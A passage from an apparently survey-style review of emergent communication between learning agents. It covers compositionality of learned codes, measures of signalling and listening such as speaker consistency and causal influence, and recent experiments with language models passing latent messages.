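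So the vocabulary reward may have worked mainly by changing the course of training. The agents used many symbols early on and later settled on fewer. If rare symbols disappear before the agents have a name for every instruction, too few symbols remain to give each instruction its own, and the agents have to combine them. Mordatch and Abbeel also tried giving the agents fewer symbols from the start, but training then got stuck on codes that confused different concepts.

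OpenAI's post instead describes the vocabulary reward as a bonus proportional to how often agents have used the word before. A bonus for every word would encourage longer messages, whereas the logarithm in the paper discourages them. This difference matters if the reward is meant to explain why the agents form sentences.

The agents also earn a reward for guessing one another's goals. In each agent's network, the part that processes another agent's symbols also produces a guess at that agent's goal. At the end of the episode, the team loses the squared difference between the guess and the truth. For example, if the action part of the goal is (1, 0, 0) and the guess is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the team loses 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The guesses do not affect the agents' actions. The reward is meant to encourage clear messages, and a speaker can earn it even if the listener has not yet learned to go to the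 right place, which eases the problem that Foerster and colleagues described.

The guessing reward probably also affected how the code divides up the world. Zhang and colleagues note that the agents received their goals as features that were already disentangled. The goal vector has separate entries for the action, the place and the agent, and a wrong guess about any of them adds separately to the loss, so a symbol that identifies only the action immediately improves the guess. The agents only had to find symbols for categories they had already been given. Even with the guessing reward, agents could keep quiet about goals that concerned only themselves, although announcing those goals would have helped the others guess.

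### How much would remain without them?

Mordatch and Abbeel attribute the compositional structure partly to the vocabulary reward, and Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, interpret the experiment the same way. But Mordatch and Abbeel report no runs that removed one pressure at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

A calculation by Plotkin and Nowak gives some reason to think that the task alone wouldn't have produced separate symbols. In their model, natural selection favours syntax only if each noun or verb occurs in more than about three events worth talking about. With two agents, two actions and three landmarks, each colour occurs in two instructions and each action in three. Both counts are at or below the threshold, yet separate symbols still formed. The comparison is loose because the threshold depends on people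 learning words one at a time from each other.

Zhang and colleagues gave the agents in their own experiment less help. The agents still learned with Gumbel-Softmax, but there was no vocabulary reward and no guessing of goals. The speaker saw an image of stacked blocks and sent 15 symbols, drawn from a vocabulary of 10, to a listener that had to build the same stacks. When the reward came only at the end of the episode, short sequences of symbols began to recur, with a frequency pattern similar to that of human languages. Zhang and colleagues consider the way these sequences carried meaning consistent with some degree of compositionality, which is well short of one symbol for each colour and action.

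It is easier to explain why the agents lack words for obvious things. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) gave a sender an eight-bit number and had it send one symbol from a vocabulary of 1,024. The receiver saw some of the bits and had to produce all eight. In successful runs, the messages carried little more information than the receiver lacked, even though the sender always saw the whole number. This held even when training was set up to encourage the sender to vary its symbols. So agents can learn to leave out what the listener already knows even when, as here, they get no reward for keeping the vocabulary small.

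Kharitonov and colleagues' result applies only partly to the particles. Their messages came closer to the minimum at lower temperatures, where the training symbols are more nearly discrete, and Mordatch and Abbeel didn't lower their temperature below 1. When the receiver already saw all eight bits, the sender still sent information, which the receiver ignored, so the particles' silence in such cases is more likely to come from the penalty for speaking. Since a single symbol has no parts, the result can explain why a code is economical but not why it is compositional.

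Mordatch and Abbeel also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on an extra reward, which is that the agents trained in many kinds of world at once. A world with a single landmark requires only action words, and a world with a single action requires only colour words. Once the agents have both sets of words, they can combine them in worlds that need both. Mordatch and Abbeel leave open whether compositional codes generally require this kind of variety or only do so in this set-up.

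### Pointing, guiding and pushing

In separate experiments, Mordatch and Abbeel switched off the symbols and changed what the agents could see of each other. The table shows the results alongside those of the main experiments.

| What the recipient can observe | What the sender does |
|---|---|
| Symbols, but not the other agents | Names the action and the landmark |
| The sender's position and gaze, but no symbols | Looks at the landmark |
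| The sender's position, but no gaze or symbols | Moves to the landmark |
| Neither the sender nor any symbols | Pushes the recipient to the landmark |

The evidence for the last three rows is illustrated examples and videos. Mordatch and Abbeel give no success rates for them, and no rewards to compare with the −0.392 for symbols. The examples show that these behaviours can occur, but not how reliably agents learn them. Later experiments on signalling by movement do measure that reliability.

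Pointing by gaze avoids the problem of the private frames because the simulator converts the others' gaze into each agent's own coordinates, which the agents couldn't do themselves. The sender can also indicate an exact position, which a single symbol can't do. Pointing is less arbitrary than a symbol, too. With three landmarks, there are six one-to-one codes, and looking at the target itself is the only one that doesn't require both agents to learn which landmark stands for which. The agents could in principle agree on another code, in which a look at the red landmark means the green one.

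Pointing counts as implicit communication because some goals in this world require an agent to look at something, so gaze has a use besides signalling. In a go-to task, though, an agent's gaze affects only the agents that see it, so it works much like an explicit channel. Zubek and colleagues criticise most models of emergent communication for giving agents ready-made symbols on a separate channel, but they count pointing and gaze here as a partial exception.

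Guiding is a more interesting case of signalling through movement. Agent A in the two-room game might step towards the goal for reasons other than signalling. Here, the sender earns nothing for being at the landmark and moving reduces the reward, so going there makes sense only if the recipient follows.

But the sender might also go there by mistake. The same network controls every agent, and it must move an agent to the landmark when that is the agent's own goal. If the network doesn't fully distinguish "I should go" from "blue should go", the sender will go to the landmark whether or not anyone is watching. Hiding the sender from the recipient would test this. In the example where the recipient could observe nothing, the sender pushed the recipient instead, which suggests that going to the landmark isn't automatic, though one example is weak evidence, especially without success rates.

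A sender that pushes the recipient to the goal isn't communicating, because a recipient that had learned nothing would end up in the same place. The team still earns its reward, so when agents can touch each other, success at a task with a hidden goal doesn't prove that any information about the goal reached the agent that needed it.

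## Question-and-answer agents whose code is not compositional

Mordatch and Abbeel rewarded their particles for reusing common symbols. In the same year, Kottur and colleagues tried a game without such a reward and compared the codes that formed as they took away the agents' symbols and memory. Nothing in this game moves, so the agents can share information only through symbols.

The game, Task & Talk, has 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. The answerer sees one object. The questioner can't see it, but is given one of six tasks, each specifying two attributes to report and their order. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends a symbol and the answerer replies with one. The questioner then names two values, such as "green" and "dotted". Both agents get a reward of 1 if both values are right and −10 otherwise. The agents are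 separate networks that learn by trial and error from this reward, with no error signal passing between them.

Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on about 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. Random guessing would get both values right 6% of the time and at least one right 44% of the time.

| Setting | Question symbols | Answer symbols | Training objects: both right | Unseen objects: both right | Unseen objects: at least one right |
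|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vocabulary | 64 | 64 | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| Smaller vocabulary | 3 | 12 | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| Minimal vocabulary, answerer without memory | 3 | 4 | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

The test was small. The percentages for both values are consistent with 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78, which would mean 13 objects with six tasks each.

With the large vocabulary, the answerer has 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible replies over the two rounds. It mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols. For example, both 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1 meant a red filled triangle. The questioner only had to recognise the object and report the two attributes, but a code like this has no pair assigned to a new object.

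The agents did not develop a compositional code even with the smaller vocabulary, which has one question symbol for each attribute and one answer symbol for each value. The questioner used its first symbol to name a pair of attributes: X for style and shape, Y for colour and shape, and Z for colour and style. It did not use its second symbol consistently. The answerer then had 144 pairs of symbols with which to identify one of 16 combinations of values. It used each pair as a unit, so the second symbol meant nothing without the first.

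Finally, Kottur and colleagues cut the number of answer symbols to four and wiped the answerer's memory between rounds. The questioner then used X to ask for the colour, Y for the shape and Z for the style. To find out the shape and colour of a red filled square, it sent Y and got 2 (square), then sent X and got 4 (red). The answer 1 meant "triangle" after Y and "blue" after X, so the reusable unit of this code is a question paired with its answer.

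### Full reward without reusable parts

Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, give a formula for a code that is unambiguous but has no reusable parts. In a small version with three colours and three shapes, red, green and blue are numbered 0, 1 and 2, as are circle, square and triangle. The first symbol is the colour minus the shape, and the second is the colour plus the shape. Both wrap around to stay between 0 and 2, so 3 becomes 0 and −1 becomes 2. The table shows the results as a, b and c, next to a compositional code.

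| Object | Compositional code | Code without parts |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | aa |
| Red square | ab | cb |
| Red triangle | ac | bc |
| Green circle | ba | bb |
| Green square | bb | ac |
| Green triangle | bc | ca |
| Blue circle | ca | cc |
| Blue square | cb | ba |
| Blue triangle | cc | ab |

Each code has nine different messages, so either one earns full reward with a matching receiver. In the compositional code, an "a" in first place always means red. In the other code, it could mean a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle, so on its own it doesn't rule out any colour or shape.

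*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* introduces a measure of this difference called positional disentanglement. For each position in a message, the measure takes the information the symbol carries about the attribute it predicts best and subtracts the information it carries about the attribute it predicts second best. It divides the result by the position's entropy (how much the symbol varies, in bits) and averages over the positions. The compositional code above scores 1 and the other scores 0.

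A non-compositional code isn't always a disadvantage. Kharitonov and Baroni scripted the sender, gave each of two attributes 31 values, and trained only the receiver. When the receiver had to name the two attributes, it got 97% of unseen combinations right with a compositional code and 8% with a non-compositional one. When it had to output the attributes' difference and sum instead, it got 6% right with the compositional code and 97% with the non-compositional one.

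### What the loss of memory does

In Kottur and colleagues' last setting, a code that works for all 64 objects must have one question for each attribute. The answerer has a fixed rule and no memory, so it always gives the same answer to the same question about an object, and the questioner has to ask two different questions. Two answers from four symbols make 16 combinations, exactly as many as there are pairs of values, so neither answer can depend on the attribute that the questioner doesn't need. Each of the three pairs of attributes needs a different pair of questions. With only three questions, each one has to serve for two pairs of attributes, such as colour with shape and shape with style. Its answer can then depend only on the attribute that those pairs share, here shape.

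If the answerer keeps its memory, non-compositional codes become possible again, even with four answer symbols, because the first question can name the pair of attributes and the two answers together can number the 16 combinations in any order. So the agents need a code because each lacks information the other has, but the limits on memory and symbols determine which codes can earn full reward.

Kottur and colleagues removed the memory and cut the vocabulary at the same time, so their results don't separate the two effects. *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (Cogswell, Lu and colleagues, 2019) tested the remaining pairings of memory and vocabulary size. With one questioner and one answerer, removing the memory made no difference to accuracy on new combinations. In larger groups, removing it helped slightly with a small vocabulary and hurt slightly with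 a large one.

This is surprising, since memory makes such a difference to which codes are possible. Part of the explanation may be that Cogswell and colleagues used a harder test. They removed from training every object with certain pairs of values, such as green and dotted. Some tasks then had fewer than 16 combinations in training, which left the agents with spare messages even without memory.

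They had good reason to change the test. Each task concerns only two attributes, and four objects share any given pair of values. With 13 objects held out at random, training almost certainly included every pair of values that the test asked about. A code with one unit for each pair could therefore have passed, even if those units had no smaller parts. Kottur and colleagues describe the code with 12 answer symbols this way, but the lack of smaller parts does not by itself explain its score of 38.5%. The answerer had 144 possible messages for the 16 pairs of values in each task, so it may have used different messages for the same pair depending on the third attribute, and then sent an unfamiliar one for a new object.

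Cogswell and colleagues also found a way to encourage compositional codes without reducing the vocabulary or memory. They trained five questioners and five answerers in changing pairs, and regularly replaced one questioner and one answerer with untrained networks. Like Kaszyński's replacement of receivers, this favours codes that are easy to learn. In the best configuration, accuracy on the harder test rose from 13% to 46%. Whether they replaced the oldest, the least accurate or randomly chosen agents made little difference.

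### Do compositional codes generalise better?

Kottur and colleagues' world may have been too small. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* describes a game in which the receiver must reproduce all the attributes of an object. With two attributes of 10 values each, agents got none of the unseen combinations right, but with 100 values each, they got almost all of them. Accuracy depended on the variety of examples as well as their number. When the researchers kept 10,000 examples but doubled the values per attribute to 200, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 22.8%, because each value then appeared with a smaller share of the other attribute's values.

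Their results are also evidence against limiting the vocabulary. In the larger worlds, the agents needed several times as many possible messages as there were objects before they could learn the task, and adding more didn't reduce accuracy on new combinations.

The codes that generalised were often not compositional. The researchers tested 141 pairings of world and channel and found a significant correlation between compositionality and accuracy on unseen combinations in only four. In one of these set-ups, codes with over 98% accuracy had positional disentanglement scores from 0.02 to 0.72. Compositionality had a clearer benefit for new receivers, which learned a fixed sender's code faster if it was more compositional (a correlation of 0.87 for receivers of the original design and 0.35 for a simpler network). This fits Cogswell and colleagues' results.

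Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, object that randomly chosen test combinations are too easy. They repeated the game with 100 values for each attribute, but included one value in only three training combinations and tested the agents on the other 196 combinations containing it. The original networks got 0% of these right. Networks with a modified attention mechanism averaged 42%, and no run did well without a high score for positional disentanglement or a similar measure. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary for good generalisation but not sufficient.

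Their comparison also depends on the networks. When they taught the original receiver a scripted compositional code, it got only 44% of the rare combinations right, while their own receiver got all of them. So the original networks probably failed partly because they couldn't make full use of even a compositional code. The two sets of results are compatible, because a network can manage without reusable parts after seeing a value in about 90 combinations, but probably not after seeing it in three.

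Later work suggests that the correlation is missing partly because of when and how the codes were measured. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that more regular codes generalise much better early in training, but that the correlation disappears once the codes are regular enough to generalise reliably. The comparison of 141 set-ups covered only agents that had mastered their training objects, so it could easily have missed an early correlation. *Information Structure in Mappings* also argues that variation within the codes hides their compositional structure from the usual measures.

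*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) looks for recurring units in emergent codes. The units tended to have one meaning each, which suggests some compositionality. But this tendency did not obviously correlate with topographic similarity, the standard measure of compositionality, which tests whether similar objects get similar messages.

### Limits on storage and on messages

Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, interpret Kottur and colleagues' restrictions as limits on what an agent can store. Suppose there are 25 objects, with five shapes and five colours. Giving each object its own message takes 5 bits, but the agent has to store 25 entries. A compositional code takes 6 bits, 3 for the shape and 3 for the colour, but the agent has to store only 10 entries. Limited storage therefore favours compositional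 codes, provided messages can be long enough for them.

Resnick and colleagues tested this with a million possible inputs, each with six properties of ten values. Twenty bits are enough to number the inputs, but a compositional code, which encodes each property separately, needs 4 bits per property, or 24 in total. The smallest networks that learned the task needed messages long enough for a compositional code, while larger networks could learn it with fewer bits. Large networks rarely memorised the inputs instead of forming compositional codes, although Resnick and colleagues had expected them to. These results apply only loosely to Kottur and colleagues' answerer, because it lost its record of the conversation but kept a network of the same size.

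More recent experiments use language models, whose networks stay fixed while they play, so researchers can directly vary what the agents remember. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.4-mini play a signalling game with eight objects and 27 possible messages. Agents that could see only the last 20 rounds reached 66% accuracy and a topographic similarity of 0.35. Agents that also shared a table of past successes reached 83% accuracy, but their topographic similarity was about zero because they could look up each object separately. Agents with a private notebook reached 65% accuracy, and their topographic similarity was also about zero.

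Resnick and colleagues' argument predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. There were only three runs of each kind, and the similarity scores varied widely between them. In the agents with the least memory, three quarters of the objects shared their usual message with another object. This can raise topographic similarity if the objects that share a message are alike.

Shorter messages may encourage compositional codes in language models. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents with tighter message budgets developed more codes whose parts could be combined in new ways, according to another language model's analysis. But these agents had already been trained on English, so they didn't have to discover that words can be combined.

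Networks that start without a language still often fail to develop a compositional one. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026) trained agents to communicate numbers of objects. The agents were accurate on numbers from training, but when they had to send an unfamiliar number as a symbol, they typically reused the symbol for the highest number they knew.

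### Symbols that work on noise

Even a single symbol can be hard to interpret. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied a game in which a sender and a receiver look at the same two photographs. The sender knows which one is the target and picks one of 100 symbols, and the receiver has to choose the target. The photographs show 463 concepts, and the two in a pair always show different ones. The agents receive each photograph as 4,096 numbers from a vision network already trained to recognise categories, rather than as pixels. In a harder version, the receiver sees different photographs of the same two concepts.

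Bouchacourt and Baroni expected the agents to represent pictures as similar when the vision network did. They measured how similar each pair of photographs was in the sender's internal representation, in the receiver's and in the original input, and correlated the results. After successful training with the same photographs, the correlation between sender and receiver was 0.98, but each agent's correlation with the input was 0.33. In the sender's representation, the similarity between two avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27, while the similarity between a cabin and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

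The researchers then replaced the photographs with random noise. Without further training, agents from the original game chose correctly 95% of the time and agents from the harder version 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. In over 99% of the noise pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the other item became the target. The agents therefore seem to compare the two inputs, and a symbol seems to mean something like "the one with more of this feature". Even if a symbol often accompanies beavers, it may not mean "beaver", because the agents could also use it when neither picture shows an animal.

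In the harder version, the best pair was right 83% of the time when the two agents saw different photographs. Their code must therefore depend on something that different photographs of a concept have in common, although this could be a typical background rather than the animal itself. Bouchacourt and Baroni go too far when they suggest that the agents learned nothing about concepts. *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* concludes more cautiously that the symbols also denote low-level features. It adds that this is partly why later researchers often gave agents a list of attributes instead of pictures. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that, with a fixed vision network, such tests show how a code relates to the input but not how communication might change what the agents perceive.

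Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, found the same drift with a newer vision network. They then penalised the agents when the similarities between their representations departed from the similarities between the input images. The agents still communicated equally well, their representations stayed close to the images, and their topographic similarity rose. But they got no better at telling apart pairs of pictures such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree, a distinction their training did not specifically require.

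## Messages that nobody listens to

The questioner in Kottur and colleagues' game can't see the object, so if it names the right colour and shape, it must have used the answers. But when an agent can succeed without listening, its success doesn't show that it used the messages. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained agents whose messages predicted the sender's next actions but hardly affected what the other agent did.

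The agents play matrix games, in which a table for each agent gives its reward for every combination of actions. In each round, the program fills both tables with new random numbers (mean 0, variance 3), so the agents' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. Both agents see both tables. One agent sends a symbol, the other replies with a symbol, and then both act at the same time. The symbols are cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect the rewards. The smallest version has two actions per agent and four symbols, and the larger versions have four actions and six symbols, or eight actions and ten symbols.

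Lowe and colleagues first kept the same tables in every round, but the agents didn't learn to signal. They settled on a single action, or cycled through their actions when their interests were opposed. Random tables make the other agent's action harder to predict, which should make messages more useful.

### How to measure signalling and listening

An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on its observations or its actions. It shows positive listening if a message from another agent changes its behaviour. Formally, positive listening requires some message m for which ‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0, where π is the listener's policy, o is its observation, 0 is a message input of all zeros, and the bars measure the distance between the resulting courses of action. Lowe and colleagues call these definitions very loose because most agents with a channel meet them to some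 degree, so the degree has to be measured.

Speaker consistency measures signalling. It is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

Here p(a, m) is the share of games in which the agent sends m and then takes a. The result is 0 if the message gives no information about the action. Instantaneous coordination, which is meant to measure listening, uses the same formula, but a is the other agent's next action.

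Suppose a speaker sends two messages equally often. The listener takes action 1 with probability 0.9 after the first message and 0.1 after the second. The four combinations of message and action then have probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. If the message made no difference, each would have probability 0.25. The mutual information between message and action is 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or about 0.53 bits.

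Suppose the listener responds this way in only half the games. In the other half, the reward tables make the opposite response better, so it takes action 1 with probability 0.1 after the first message and 0.9 after the second. Across all games, each action follows each message half the time. All four combinations have probability 0.25, and instantaneous coordination is 0, even though the message strongly affects the listener's action in every game. Instantaneous coordination therefore works best when each symbol always calls for the same action. Peters and colleagues caution that agents should not treat messages as mere directives.

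The instantaneous coordination score can also be positive when nobody listens. Suppose both agents see a traffic light, and whenever it is red, A sends x and B stops. The message then predicts B's action even if B never receives it. Lowe and colleagues list a positive score as sufficient evidence of listening, but it is sufficient only if nothing else links the message to the action.

Their own measure, the causal influence of communication, avoids both problems by intervening. In each game, the experimenter keeps the tables fixed, gives the listener every possible message in turn, and records its action probabilities. The mutual information is calculated within each game and then averaged over T games:

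CIC = (1/T) Σ_games Σₘ Σₐ p(m) p(a | m) log [p(a | m) / p(a)]

In the example, this gives 0.53 bits in both kinds of game, so the average is also 0.53.

The printed formula has a weakness because p(m) is the probability that the speaker sends m in that particular game. In the two-room game, a perfect speaker always sends x when the goal is on the left, so x has probability 1 in that episode and the formula gives 0, even though B relies on the symbol completely. Weighting every possible message equally solves this problem and gives 1 bit.

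### Signals without an audience

Trained agents had much higher speaker consistency than agents that sent random symbols (0.187 versus 0.001 in one set of 2×2 tests). They also scored higher on context independence, a measure from Bogin and colleagues of how closely each concept is tied to a single symbol. When Lowe and colleagues plotted the policies for 2×2 games, one agent seemed to announce its next action clearly.

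They then repeated the training with three changes, one at a time. They replaced each message with a random one before it arrived, left the message output untrained, or gave each agent separate networks for actions and messages. The speaker consistency below is always measured on the message the agent sent, not the random replacement. The values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 bit is 0.69 nats).

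| Training | Consistency, 2×2 | Consistency, 4×4 | Consistency, 8×8 | Reward, 2×2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 |
| Untrained message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 |

When the messages were scrambled, an agent's signal couldn't affect its partner or its reward. The signals were still just as consistent as before, so their usefulness can't explain that consistency.

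The cause is in the network, where each agent's observation passes through two shared layers before separate output layers choose the action and the message. To choose actions well, the last shared layer must represent games that call for action 1 differently from games that call for action 2. The message output uses the same representation, so even random weights will usually make some symbols more likely before action 1 and others more likely before action 2. The connection doesn't have to be strong. If two actions are equally common, and a symbol precedes one 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time, the speaker consistency is 0.19 nats, close to the measured value.

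Separate networks remove this connection. Lowe and colleagues say that the consistency then disappears completely, which is roughly true for the 2×2 and 8×8 games. In the 4×4 games, however, consistency was still 0.124, compared with 0.008 for random symbols. The shared layers may therefore not be the only cause of the consistency.

They also measured causal influence directly. The reported minimums for the three sizes of game are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, which are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available messages. The printed formula has a minimum of 0, so the reported figures must come from a slightly different calculation. The average in the 8×8 games was 2.303, the minimum for that size, which means no measurable influence.

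In the 2×2 games, measured influence averaged 1.408. If the calculation adds a constant, the real influence was 0.022 nats, or about 0.03 bits, far below the 0.53 bits in the example. Measured influence was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of 2×2 games, 97.9% of 4×4 games and 99.9% of 8×8 games. The messages may have mattered more in the other tenth of the 2×2 games, which averaged about 0.3 bits each if they accounted for all the influence. But the agents earned almost the same reward when the messages were scrambled, so any listening brought them little benefit.

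### Nothing left to tell

The agents ignore messages about their opponent's next action, and these messages repeat what the listener can already work out. Both agents see both reward tables, and an opponent's action depends mostly on those tables. Lowe and colleagues trained additional networks, called probes, to predict the opponent's action, and the probes did about equally well with and without the opponent's message.

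In terms of the two-room game, B can see the goal. A message could still help the agents choose between two equally good outcomes, but they can also do this with a convention based on the tables, such as choosing the outcome with the highest combined reward.

The experiment shows that signalling can appear without listening, but not how often this happens in tasks that hide information. Lowe and colleagues don't claim that it is common, but they expect it to be possible wherever actions and messages share layers. They found it again when agents played repeated games and remembered the last five rounds. Mordatch and Abbeel's particles also act as well as send symbols, so charts of their symbols wouldn't prove that they listen. The much lower reward earned by particles without a channel is better evidence.

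### Which test supports which claim

The table combines Lowe and colleagues' recommendations with the limitations described above.

| Test | What it can establish | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency | Messages are related to the sender's next action | Misses messages about anything else and doesn't test listening |
| Context independence | Each concept has its own symbol | Penalises synonyms and doesn't test listening |
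| Variety of messages (entropy) | Neither signalling nor listening | Is lowest for an agent that always sends the same symbol |
| Instantaneous coordination | Messages are related to the receiver's next action | Can miss real listening, or arise from something both agents see |
| Weights on the message input | No listening, if they are all zero | Other values prove nothing |
| Higher reward after training with a channel | Both signalling and listening | Agents may coordinate equally well by convention |
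| Causal influence | Changing the message changes the receiver's action | The one-step version misses later effects |

The test of reward requires two separate training runs, one with a channel and one without. If the agents were trained once and the channel was then silenced, a drop in reward would be hard to interpret. A network that has always received one of four symbols may behave erratically when its message input is suddenly all zeros, even if the symbols never carried useful information. The formal definition of positive listening has the same problem because it also compares a message with zeros. An agent that reacts identically to every symbol but differently to zeros would count as a listener.

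Experiments with language models show how large this error can be. The same tests apply to these models, although they didn't invent a code through reinforcement learning. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) studied systems in which one model passes another its key-value cache, the internal record it builds while reading. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the receiver's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, while replacing it with the cache from a different question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The receiver needed a normal-looking cache, but it hardly mattered which question the cache was about.

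The result was very different when the sender had facts that the receiver lacked. The sender saw four made-up pairs of names and words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the right cache, the main model answered every question correctly. With a cache about irrelevant pairs, it was right 23% to 25% of the time, about the same as guessing. This fits the explanation for Lowe and colleagues' result, since in both cases a message's content matters little to a receiver that can manage without it.

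Comparing a message with silence can also understate how much the receiver responds to content. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, gave two models different facts needed to answer a science question and trained a channel between them. The receiver was right 80.8% of the time with the correct message, 72.6% with none, and 46.8% with a message from another question. The correct message raised accuracy by only 8.2 points over silence, but swapping it for the wrong one lowered accuracy by 34 points, because the receiver also followed misleading messages.

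An overall score can hide two opposite effects. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, adapted the measures of signalling, listening and causal influence to language models. In a small test with school mathematics problems, receiving a message lowered one model's accuracy by only 1.00 point. A message about a different problem lowered it by 6.17 points, and having the right content recovered 5.17 of those points. A message that the receiver produced for itself, with the same amount of computation, worked about as well as the sender's, so a second agent may add nothing even when the content matters.

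### When listening harms the speaker

Causal influence shows that a message affects the receiver, but not that both agents benefit. The difference matters when their interests conflict. In Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues' *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), a sender and a receiver have different targets on a circle. The sender knows its own target and sends a message, and the receiver then picks a point. Each agent loses in proportion to the distance between that point and its own target. If the receiver guesses at random, that distance averages 90 degrees for each agent.

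If the targets are 120 degrees apart and the receiver learns to work out its own target from the message, the receiver loses 0 and the sender loses 120. Their combined loss falls from 180 to 120, which looks like successful communication, but the sender would have done better if the receiver had learned nothing. Noukhovitch and colleagues found results close to this when messages were continuous numbers and the targets were 120 or 150 degrees apart. They call this manipulation and propose that signalling should count as communication only if both agents benefit.

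Agents can also learn to withhold information. In a negotiation game, the agent that moved first did best when neither side could see the other's proposals. When it was given a channel that let it reveal or hide its proposal, it chose to hide it. A lack of signalling therefore doesn't always mean that the agents failed to learn.

### Finding the moments when messages matter

Lowe and colleagues' games last one round, but in most situated tasks a message may matter at one step and be useless at the next. In *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024) studied two games with many steps and two-way messages. In a version of Pong, two agents move up and down to catch two balls. In Collectors, two agents move around a plane and must reach each target before its countdown ends. In both games, the agents can't see each other. Each catch earns a reward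 of 1, while a miss gives both agents −1 and ends the episode. At every step, each agent receives the message the other sent one step earlier. The agents have no memory.

Wolff and colleagues first trained agents with and without a channel, as Lowe and colleagues recommend. In Pong, the reward levelled off at about 25 without messages and rose above 100 with them. In Collectors, it was about 10 without messages and up to 40 with them. Longer messages didn't help in Pong, and in Collectors they slowed learning.

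Wolff and colleagues then used saliency, which measures how strongly a tiny change in each input would alter the network's output, to track the use of messages during training. The message inputs became more important as the reward rose, though less clearly for longer messages. Saliency takes little compute but is noisy, so they recommend it mainly for exploratory analysis.

To examine trained agents more closely, they used a perturbation test. At each step, they replaced the incoming message with each alternative in turn and measured the change in the agent's action probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₐ P(a) log [P(a)/Q(a)], where P and Q are the probabilities before and after the replacement. They counted the agent as sensitive to the message if the largest divergence exceeded 0.02. This threshold is low. With two actions, a shift from 50–50 to 40–60 just exceeds it. Unlike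 the printed formula for causal influence, this test can detect listening even when the sender always sends the same message in a given situation.

Sensitivity came in bursts in Pong and was more frequent in Collectors. To check that the high-sensitivity steps were the ones that mattered, Wolff and colleagues replaced messages with noise only when sensitivity was low, only when it was high, or throughout. The table gives the average episode length, which is greater when the agents play better.

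| Game | No noise | Noise when sensitivity is low | Noise when sensitivity is high | Noise throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 1 symbol | 844.0 | 803.1 | 443.9 | 460.4 |
| Collectors, 1 symbol | 231.1 | 256.4 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Collectors, 4 symbols | 99.4 | 84.9 | 83.4 | 76.2 |

With one symbol, noise hurt performance mostly at the sensitive steps. (For Collectors, the paper's text gives a fall from 272.7 to 38.2 instead of 231.1 to 47.0, but the pattern is the same.) With four symbols in Collectors, noise hurt performance by similar amounts at both kinds of step, so the test no longer identified the important moments.

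The noise test also shows why separate training runs are necessary. Wolff and colleagues report that noise made the one-symbol agents in Collectors do worse than agents that had never had a channel. The drop measures how much the agents had come to depend on messages, so it overstates how much the messages had improved their play.

To find out what information the messages carried, the researchers trained diagnostic classifiers, small networks that predict a chosen fact from the messages. In Pong, the classifiers predicted which agent was higher up. They were right about 70% of the time from the two agents' messages alone, and about 90% of the time from one agent's full observation, which included the message it had received. In Collectors, they predicted which target each agent would be moving towards five steps later, and the corresponding figures were mostly about 79% and 95%.

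The messages therefore carried some information about positions and plans. But the higher figures don't show that the agents combined messages with what they saw, because an agent's observation might reveal the answer on its own. An agent close to one ball could guess that its partner was near the other. Wolff and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but report no classifier given only the observation. Lowe and colleagues' probes included that comparison, which showed that their agents' messages were redundant.

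Wolff and colleagues conclude that agents send meaningful messages, and respond to them, only when they need to coordinate. The one-symbol results support the claim about responding, which is striking because sending messages carried no penalty. The claim about sending remains untested, since the classifiers learned only from steps at which the listener was sensitive to messages. The messages it ignored at other steps may have been just as informative.

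## Signalling by movement when there is no channel

Wolff and colleagues' agents couldn't see each other, so messages were the only link between them. Other researchers remove the messages but let agents observe each other's movements. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents communicated by pointing and guiding when they had no messages, but the evidence was a handful of examples. Two later studies measured how strongly agents affected each other through ordinary movement.

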